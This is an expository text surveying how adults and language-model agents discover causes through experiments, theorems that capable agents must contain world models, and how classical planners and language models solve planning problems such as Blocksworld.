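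A good test divides the remaining explanations as evenly as possible. Putting all four objects on the detector is useless, because it lights up under every explanation. Object A alone would light it under only three of the 12, so the likeliest result, darkness, would eliminate just three. A and B together would light it under six and leave it dark under the other six. Whatever happens, half the explanations go, which is a gain of one bit of information (log₂ of 12/6). If the detector in fact needs both A and C, an efficient investigation might go like this:

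| Objects tested | Detector | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Dark | 6 |
| A, B, C | Lit | 3 |
| A, C | Lit | 2 |
| C | Dark | 1 |

The experimenter can stop here because only one explanation is left. Knowing when to stop is harder when tests cost money or the detector is unreliable. With an unreliable detector, a single dark result makes an explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, and if tests cost money, the experimenter has to decide whether another one is worth the money.

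Most people start by testing objects one at a time. If either blicket is enough to light the detector, three tests will identify the pair. If the detector needs both, it stays dark in all three tests. This rules out the "either" rule but leaves all six pairs possible. A positive result from two objects tested together is also less informative than one from a single object, because if A and B light the detector together, the cause might be A, B or the combination.

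The two-object rule is harder only for someone who tests in this way. An experimenter who left out a different object each time and put on all the others would identify a two-object rule in three tests, but would have trouble with the other rule. In the example above, an experimenter who chooses tests well needs at most four steps to find the answer under either rule.

### Adults and language models on the same detector

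In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 306 adults and six language models. Two of the four objects were blickets, but participants did not know how many there were, which left 32 possible combinations of blickets and rule. A third of the adults chose their own tests, 51 under each rule. Each model ran 24 trials per rule. The table counts the trials in which the participant or model identified both the blickets and the rule.

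| | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

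Every model did worse under the two-object rule, as the adults did. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remain below the "top human" level, but no model could have exceeded that level, because they define top humans as the participants who got everything right.

Adults ran 9.6 tests on average when the detector needed both objects and 6.4 when either was enough. Those who solved the two-object version averaged 11.2, so those who failed must have run fewer tests on average. Adults moved gradually from single objects to pairs, while the best performers moved quickly to well-chosen combinations, and GPT-5's testing partly resembled theirs. Children may explore differently, since they performed about 12.4 actions under either rule in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational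 Models* (2022).

Some of the other adults watched a participant choose tests freely and saw the results. Under the two-object rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose their own tests. Others proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. Planning tests evidently helps people little if they don't see the results of their own tests.

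These models date from 2025. Another model from that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved every standard trial without a special harness in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026). Because the standard task was too easy, the researchers changed the rule without warning. At first the detector needed A and B, but after a set number of successes it needed C, D and E.

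They compared the bare model with two kinds of scaffolding, meaning structure the harness adds to guide the model. The lighter version took the model through four stages: trying single objects, trying combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The fuller version added a monitor, a smaller model that checked for signs that the rules had changed and prompted the agent to investigate if it found any.

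When the agent saw at least one result under the new rule, the bare model was right in 22 of 30 runs, the staged version in 31 of 33 and the monitored version in 41 of 43. The stages therefore improved the search, but they also led the agent to trigger the change more often, and in 14 of 50 runs it then answered before seeing any result under the new rule. Adding the monitor reduced this to 3 of 50. Across all runs, including those that ended before the change, accuracy was 70% for the bare model, 68% with stages and 90% with both stages and the monitor.

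Alderete and colleagues present the monitor as a way for an agent to expand its set of hypotheses, but the designers had already written the missing hypothesis into the harness. All eight of the bare model's wrong answers after seeing the new rule named all five objects, so it had detected the change but had not narrowed down the cause. When the detector worked only 70% of the time, scaffolding did not help, and all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. When the order of placement mattered, the bare model scored 20% and the fully scaffolded one 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

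### CausaLab: the answer and the mechanism

An experimenter who finds the rule in a blicket task has found the whole mechanism, but in larger systems an agent may be able to predict an outcome without knowing the full mechanism. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores prediction and knowledge of the mechanism separately. Its agent works in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations link a crystal's properties to its resonance frequency. The agent receives some past measurements, adjusts properties of one crystal and observes what else changes. Each adjustment shifts a property's baseline but leaves its other causes acting on it, so it is milder than the interventions described earlier. The agent then predicts the frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same equations. Throughout, it records its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency.

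The main experiments, published in May 2026, covered GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5 with and without written reasoning. Starting from two past measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in all 50 systems with three variables, but in only 64% of those with seven. GPT-5 mini fell from 90% to 16%. The researchers also varied the evidence available to GPT-5.2 in systems with six variables:

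| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| 20 past measurements | 92% | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.31 |
| 5 past measurements and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that correct predictions often do not reflect knowledge of the mechanism. The detailed scores for the top row support a milder conclusion, that the agent had learned the part of the mechanism the prediction required and left out the rest. Every arrow it drew was correct, and so was its equation for the frequency, but it drew only about a third of the arrows in the system.

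Agents working from interventions alone drew the worst graphs. The researchers' explanation is that experiments become useful only after past measurements have narrowed the possibilities. With six variables and only interventions, GPT-5 mini predicted at most 16% of frequencies correctly, and its graphs scored no higher than 0.15. With four variables and only interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted at least 98% of frequencies correctly, yet the coefficients in its written equations scored below 0.35. It is hard to see how it could be right about an unseen crystal almost every time without a nearly correct equation, so it had probably worked out more than its written hypotheses show.

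Many agents also stopped too soon. GPT-5 mini left about half its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs. In failed runs, its final hypothesis usually contradicted measurements it had already made. When the model had to check its hypothesis against the collected data before answering, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 60%. This modest gain, six more correct answers out of 50, required no new experiments. Giving the model a well-chosen series of interventions raised its accuracy to 90%, although its causal graphs became slightly worse.

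### Newer models and harder systems

Models from early 2026 often used experiments badly. Deb and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 small datasets, let them make a few interventions, and scored the arrows in the causal graphs they produced. Sonnet's F1 was 0.32 and GPT-5.4's was 0.23, about the same as random graphs. The PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 0.43. Sonnet did slightly better, at 0.36, when it could not intervene.

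By late 2026 the best models were much stronger. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on finding the direct causes of an outcome. Agents had a limited budget for observations and experiments, and the variables had random strings for names, so they couldn't rely on remembered facts. If A affects the outcome only through B, changing A will change the outcome even though A is not a direct cause. To rule this out, the agent has to run a controlled experiment, varying A while holding the other variables fixed.

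In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the exact set of causes in every system. Three other models ran none until the researchers gave them a written five-step procedure. They then found the exact set in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. Astra's result contradicts the older claim that language models can recall known causes but cannot infer new ones from evidence, at least for systems with no hidden variables.

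Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of errors in their linear systems to how agents designed experiments rather than to the conclusions they drew from them. Most of those errors come from a single model, Sonnet 4.6, which often ran no controlled experiments. When given the results of controlled experiments, it identified the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. But the 94.4% figure does not account for what agents could have learned from the observations they had already collected. In most failed runs with stored data, a standard regression on those observations would have corrected nearly all the errors. Much of the failure was therefore in analysis, since agents often had the evidence they needed but did not use it, as in CausaLab.

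*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem that resembles the conveyor repair. Output has fallen at a simulated greenhouse, data center or other facility, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls, but some only relieve symptoms, and the cause may be hidden. To pass, the agent must explain the cause and recommend a fix that recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Astra's fixes worked in 53% of cases, whether or not it explained the cause correctly. A short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them did nearly as well.

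The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but only about half their investigations tried a fix that worked. The others usually had the wrong dose or lacked a second control. As with the blicket detector, some models found combinations especially hard. When two controls worked mainly together, Astra found a fix in 61% of cases and Opus 5.5 in 3%. When two independent faults each caused part of the loss, no model fixed more than 6% of cases.

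Some of the failures came from the harness. At each step, each agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could use code to reread earlier data. When Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues let the agents see the whole history, Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, while Sol's did not change.

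## Whether a general agent must have a model of its world

GPT-5.2's results in CausaLab suggest that an agent can do well with a partial model of its environment, and some researchers think it doesn't need one at all. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in "Intelligence without representation" that the world is its own best model. An agent built on this principle looks to see whether a conveyor is running instead of predicting it, acts on what it sees, and looks again. A historical study also called *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks's later remark that critics often attacked the paper "for advocating absolutely no representation".

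*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) grants that many successful agents support Brooks's view because they are model-free, meaning their designers gave them no explicit model of the environment. But such agents may still learn a model implicitly, and if every capable agent does, Brooks is right only that designers don't need to build one in.

The best-known argument for the opposing view is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that ...". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within limits, as a thermostat does. The paper's proof does not establish the claim in its title. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the paper defines both "model" and "good" too loosely. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator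 that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. A device that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, but it would be odd to call such a device a model.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that does hold for every regulator. It defines a good regulator as an agent for which there is a set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once inside. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with its sensor readings. But the observer supplies part of this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, as in a device with only one internal state, whose "belief" never changes. In this sense even Brooks's robots have models, so the theorem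 cannot settle the dispute. Stronger conclusions require assuming that the agent can do more than keep one system within limits.

### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that must keep making good decisions when someone intervenes on its environment. The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. An intervention may fix a variable, shift it or add noise to it, and may occur with some probability. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's decisions maximize expected utility under all such interventions, those decisions alone determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility.

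An example shows how decisions can reveal causes. A technician is about to visit a stopped machine and has room in the van for only one spare part, a bearing or a fuse. Exactly one of these parts has failed in the machine. The technician's utility is 1 for bringing the right part and 0 otherwise. An outsider wants to find p, the probability that the bearing has failed if someone sets the machine's load to heavy.

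The outsider tells the technician that with probability q someone set the load to heavy, and that otherwise someone fitted a new bearing, so the fuse must be at fault. Bringing the bearing succeeds with probability qp, and bringing the fuse succeeds with probability 1 − qp. The two choices are equally good when

q = 1 / (2p)

The outsider repeats the question with different values of q. If the technician switches from the fuse to the bearing at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. Similar questions about a light load, with a seized bearing as the alternative, might give a probability of 0.3. The difference means that the load affects the bearing. The outsider can learn this without asking about causes, because the technician could not have switched at the right points without the right probabilities.

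The full proof repeats this step. As *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains, an agent that controls the utility despite disturbances must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on back through the graph. The recovered model can include variables the agent never observes.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **The decision does not affect the environment.** Loading a van cannot change which part has failed. The assumption suits diagnosis and prediction but excludes most of the repair itself. Richens and Everitt expected that it was only a convenience, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot handling tools in a factory.
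- **The best decision depends on the environment.** If one spare part fixed every fault, the technician could always bring it and would need to know nothing.
- **The environment is not finely balanced.** A variable might change how much outcomes vary while leaving their average exactly the same, and then no decision would reveal it. Such exact coincidences have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from a smooth distribution.
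- **The agent knows which intervention has occurred.** This makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced changes is at least as hard.

The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have part of the causal model. They prove that near-optimal decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The approximate model's graph may omit weak causal links. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions under all these interventions, so the model is necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

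This is close to the proof Pearl would need to claim that a capable network contains an unrecognized causal model. It also limits what training can achieve. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. If the training data and the learner's assumptions don't determine those relations, no learning method can guarantee good decisions in every such ward.

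### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should attempt the repair if that is more likely to succeed, so it has to compare the two options before acting.

In this framework, an environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. A transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and these chances never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes environments where, for example, a motor can burn out permanently. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. An agent's failure rate is at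 most d if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and d is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The theorem concerns the agent's policy, the rule that gives its next action for each goal and each history of events. For any n above 1, the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error no greater than

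√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5, the bound takes these values:

| Failure rate d | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An agent that handles long sequences must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it fails often. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a fault has probability 0.01, an agent with d = 0.1 at depth 101 may be wrong by about 0.015, which is more than the fault's probability. The agent could act as if the fault never happens and still meet the standard.

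The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a stopped machine restarts with probability 0.7 when the agent presses a button. The agent will press the button on ten separate occasions and may choose either of two goals, at most r restarts or more than r. Each goal requires a different first action, so an observer can see which one the agent has chosen.

| r | Chance of at most r restarts | Chance of more than r | Better goal |
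|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An optimal agent changes its choice between r = 6 and r = 7, so the observer can infer that the probability of a restart lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More trials narrow the range. An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late, which widens the range.

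Agents with only immediate goals do not need to know the size of transition probabilities. If an agent wants the machine to start at the next press, and the green button is more likely to work than the red one, it should press green whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of a transition probability. Brooks's principle of sensing and reacting is easiest to defend for such agents. Looking again will show whether the last press worked, but it will not help the maintenance robot decide in advance between a difficult repair and a search for an engineer.

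The researchers tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of experience from random actions, and those with more experience could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance is enough for the extraction to work, though the test environment was very small.

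### Why new environments demand more than new goals

The two theorems require an agent to know different things. In the earlier example of a machine that may vibrate and may run hot, suppose that one of these causes the other within a single time step, and that the agent can start the machine, stop it or change its speed. To plan for any goal, the agent needs the probability of each combination of vibration and heat after each action. Those probabilities can be the same whichever causes the other, so an agent could pursue every goal optimally without knowing which is the cause.

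Now someone clamps the machine so that it cannot vibrate. Whether it will still run hot depends on the direction of the causal arrow between vibration and heat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If clamping had been one of the agent's own actions, the transition probabilities would already have included its effect. The agent therefore needs the extra causal knowledge for changes it cannot make itself. A system working outside a laboratory will constantly meet such changes, for example when other people intervene or parts wear.

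Transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they describe the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge their agents must have. They suggest that different capabilities may require different levels of causal knowledge, in a hierarchy like Pearl's.

### Randomized agents and hidden states

The theorem about goals originally covered only agents that see everything and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. Randomness matters because an agent could toss a coin between the two goals in the restart example. Its chance of success would always be at least half the best possible, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below 1/2. For n trials, the error is at most

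√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d) )

Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for the action and one for its result. One additional sub-goal fixes the agent's first action, so a goal of depth 101 has 50 trials. With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never randomizes.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal such as "at most seven restarts in ten" covers 968 orders of success and failure, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting it. For agents that do not randomize, a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row is enough, and the error shrinks faster as depth increases. The competence this requires of the agent is less peculiar, although few real tasks take this form either.

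The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can act at random until the required events have happened. It needs the transition probability only to choose the better goal, and it may achieve that goal without knowing it. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying world. The theorem might also be false if taking too long were penalized, as it would be for a technician who must find a hidden fault by noon.

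### Models that are accurate only in places

Both versions of the theorem assume that one failure rate covers all goals up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that non-optimal agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone cannot stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals become deeper without limit. Such agents have no memory, so they cannot tell which sub-goals they have already achieved. The proof does not cover language-model agents that keep notes.

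Small errors would cause similar trouble for agents with memory, though. An agent that loses 1% of its chance of success at each sub-goal, relative to the best possible agent, still has 90% of the best agent's chance at depth 11, but only 36% at depth 101. If P = 0.5, the error bound of Richens and colleagues falls to about 0.12 near depth 100 and then rises, because the growing failure rate outweighs the extra depth. Competence at long goals implies an accurate model, but an agent that makes small errors may never be competent at goals long enough for the bound to be tight.

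Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is at most d, with d below 1/2, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)) + dP(1 − P) / (1 − 2d)

With P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and n = 101, this gives 0.04. Here greater depth cannot make up for a high failure rate, because only the left-hand term shrinks as n grows. The procedure also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to check whether the agent qualifies, so it can be used to audit an agent in a simulator but not to learn facts about an environment that nobody has measured.

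They also show why behavior alone can mislead. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would count as competent. For example, a technician who replaces the fuse at every stoppage would look excellent in a world where only fuses failed. An observer who assumes the technician is competent would infer that the technician has learned that only fuses fail. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly, in which case its policy reveals less than it knows.

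Lu and colleagues built an agent that plans with a model learned from limited experience, and used it to test their check for which parts of a model are accurate. In a maze of 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper. This shows that the check can find the accurate parts of a model, but it does not show whether an agent without an explicit model would develop one.

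### Having the information and using it

The theorems establish that a competent agent's policy contains information about its environment, but not that the agent stores this information in one place or consults it when it acts. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem about goals, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from it, even though looking up actions in the table involves no planning. Richens and colleagues say that their proof shows that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

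Brooks's claim still holds as advice to engineers, because these proofs do not require a designer to build a separate model. Richens and colleagues think their result removes a main reason for avoiding one, however, since the agent has to learn the information anyway. If Brooks's claim is that agents can be general without this information, it is false wherever the proofs' assumptions hold.

In the theorem about goals, "general" means only that an agent can pursue many goals in one environment. The agent must also make its first choice well, before it has tried anything. Definitions of AGI focus more on the range of tasks a system can handle, including unfamiliar ones. A person starting work on an unknown machine has no accurate model of it and would fail the theorem's test at first. The theorem implies that this person will need a model to become reliable at long tasks with the machine.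 For AGI, the ability to acquire models quickly may therefore matter more than having any particular model.

Current systems also probably do not meet the competence assumption. The failure rate d is a worst case, so complete failure at a single goal makes d equal to 1 and the bound meaningless. The best model in ACED found no working fix in almost half the cases. This makes a low d unlikely, although the result is not itself a failure rate in the theorem's sense, because the test did not measure the best possible performance. Experiments, including those that look inside the network, are still needed to determine whether such a system has a world model.

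None of the theorems covers self-correction. Their conditions concern only how well an agent chooses or how often it succeeds, so an agent that never noticed its mistakes would still qualify if it made few enough. The argument for self-correction is practical, because some mistakes are almost certain in long tasks.

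## Finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal

An agent can know what each action does and still not know which actions to take, or in what order. Researchers in automated planning study this problem in a form that defines exactly what counts as a solution. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In the conveyor repair, "power off" would be a precondition of "open the housing". A planning problem consists of a starting state, the available actions and a goal, which is a set of facts that should be true at the end. A sequence of actions solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last one.

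Planning programs usually read such problems in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For a lift that carries passengers between floors, the domain defines the kinds of objects and actions, and the task adds a particular building, its passengers and their destinations. In this classical form, actions always have their stated effects and the starting state is fully known, so a short program can check any proposed plan.

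### A puzzle with three blocks

The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. It has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on X; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y |
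| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y; the hand is empty |

Suppose C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

If a planner begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again so that it can put B on C. If it begins with "B on C" instead, it can put B there at once because nothing is on C. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower, which the planner has to take apart before it can move A.

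The shortest plan starts on one sub-goal, leaves it to complete the other, and then returns:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No plan is shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Many planners of the early 1970s worked on one sub-goal at a time and could not find this plan.

### Why planners need a heuristic

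A computer could solve the puzzle by trying everything, since three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements. But exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as blocks are added, because five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have almost 59 million, and twenty have about 3 × 10²⁰.

A heuristic is an estimate of how many actions remain between a state and the goal. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method from 1968, always explores the state with the lowest value of

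f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the number of actions taken to reach state s and h(s) is the heuristic's estimate of the number still needed. A good heuristic for Blocksworld counts two actions for each block that must still move, or one if the hand already holds it. In the puzzle it gives these values:

| Moves so far | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C to the table | 2 | 4 | 6 |
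| C to the table, B onto C | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C to the table, A onto B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B onto C, with C still on A | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Both false starts have a higher f, so A* finishes the six-action plan without following either of them any further.

This heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a shortest plan. A heuristic that overestimated might steer the search away from the best route.

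Satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, can be much easier than optimal planning, which requires a shortest one. In Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, but it is wasteful if only a few blocks have to move. An optimal planner must also rule out every shorter alternative, so the largest problems it can solve are much smaller.

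### Search written out in text

A classical planner stores states in memory and computes each new one from the rules, so it cannot take an illegal step. Many such planners will find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A reasoning model must track the state in the text it writes, and nothing prevents it from taking an illegal step, such as lifting a block that has another on top. But it may split a problem into its separate parts, while a general-purpose planner needlessly searches combinations of them.

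In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which Gemini 3 Pro had to put block 3 on block 16, starting from 50 blocks in six towers. The input listed facts such as "34 is on 3" in scrambled order, so the towers were not apparent. According to a summary of the model's reasoning, the model traced each tower upward one block at a time and found seven blocks above block 3 and three above block 16. It then removed those ten blocks and put block 3 on block 16. Moving 11 blocks at two actions each takes 22 actions, which is the minimum.

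When the model succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. This suggests that it works through a plan one step at a time. It is weaker evidence of what happens at each step, because Google releases only summaries of the reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer.

### Looking ahead inside the network

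A network might also plan without writing anything down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict test for this. An internal representation of a coming word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an", not "a", if the next word will be "accountant".

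In tests of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest consistently got "an" right. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying those features fivefold corrected many of their mistakes. The features therefore influence the choice, but they show planning only one word ahead.

Writing rhymes requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". The model represented the rhyme before reaching it, and altering that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The Qwen-3 models also often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

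*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that finding information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a simple classifier could identify the next line's rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in every other model, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the previous line when generating the rhyming word.

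Look-ahead also weakens quickly with distance. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that in two open models, internal activity predicted much less about words further ahead. Networks can learn to look further, since a 2024 study cited by Ma and Rui found look-ahead in a network trained to play chess. For language models, the evidence so far covers a few words or a line of verse, mostly in models small by current standards. Language models probably depend on what they write down to make long plans.

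### The argument that language models cannot plan

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released in 2023, turns PDDL tasks into plain-language questions. One of its domains, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules as Blocksworld but different names for the objects and relations. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that this removes verbal cues and tests whether a model has learned the underlying structure. Changing the names does not affect a classical planner. The language models of the time often wrote plausible plans that failed when checked, and they did even worse when the names changed.

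In a 2024 position paper whose title begins "LLMs can't plan, but can help planning", Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models retrieve approximate pieces of plans from their training text and lack a world model for working out what each action changes. This would explain both results, because pieces of familiar plans look plausible without fitting together, and new names remove the cues that retrieval depends on. They recommended a division of labor called LLM-Modulo, in which a model proposes plans and a sound external program checks them. Related work, summarized in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), found that plans got worse when models criticized their own work without help, and improved when external checkers were used.

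Better models could overturn the argument's observation about how badly models performed and cast doubt on its explanation for that performance. They would not affect its point about guarantees, because a model that is usually right still cannot certify that a particular plan is valid.

### Language models against competition winners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested the observation on much harder problems. It used 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, all newly generated so that models could not have seen the solutions. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can require more than a thousand steps, while PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

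Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The baselines were three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition. Each had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. The table shows the number of tasks solved, out of 45 in each domain, by the strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, and by two of the language models.

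| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
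| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of the progress within OpenAI's series came with GPT-5. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. The newer models can plan, although it was fair to say in 2023 that language models could not.

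Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is small, and because each task was attempted only once, a second run might narrow or reverse it. The planners also have different strengths. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, compared with 247 for the best language model for each domain. The two approaches seem level on this set.

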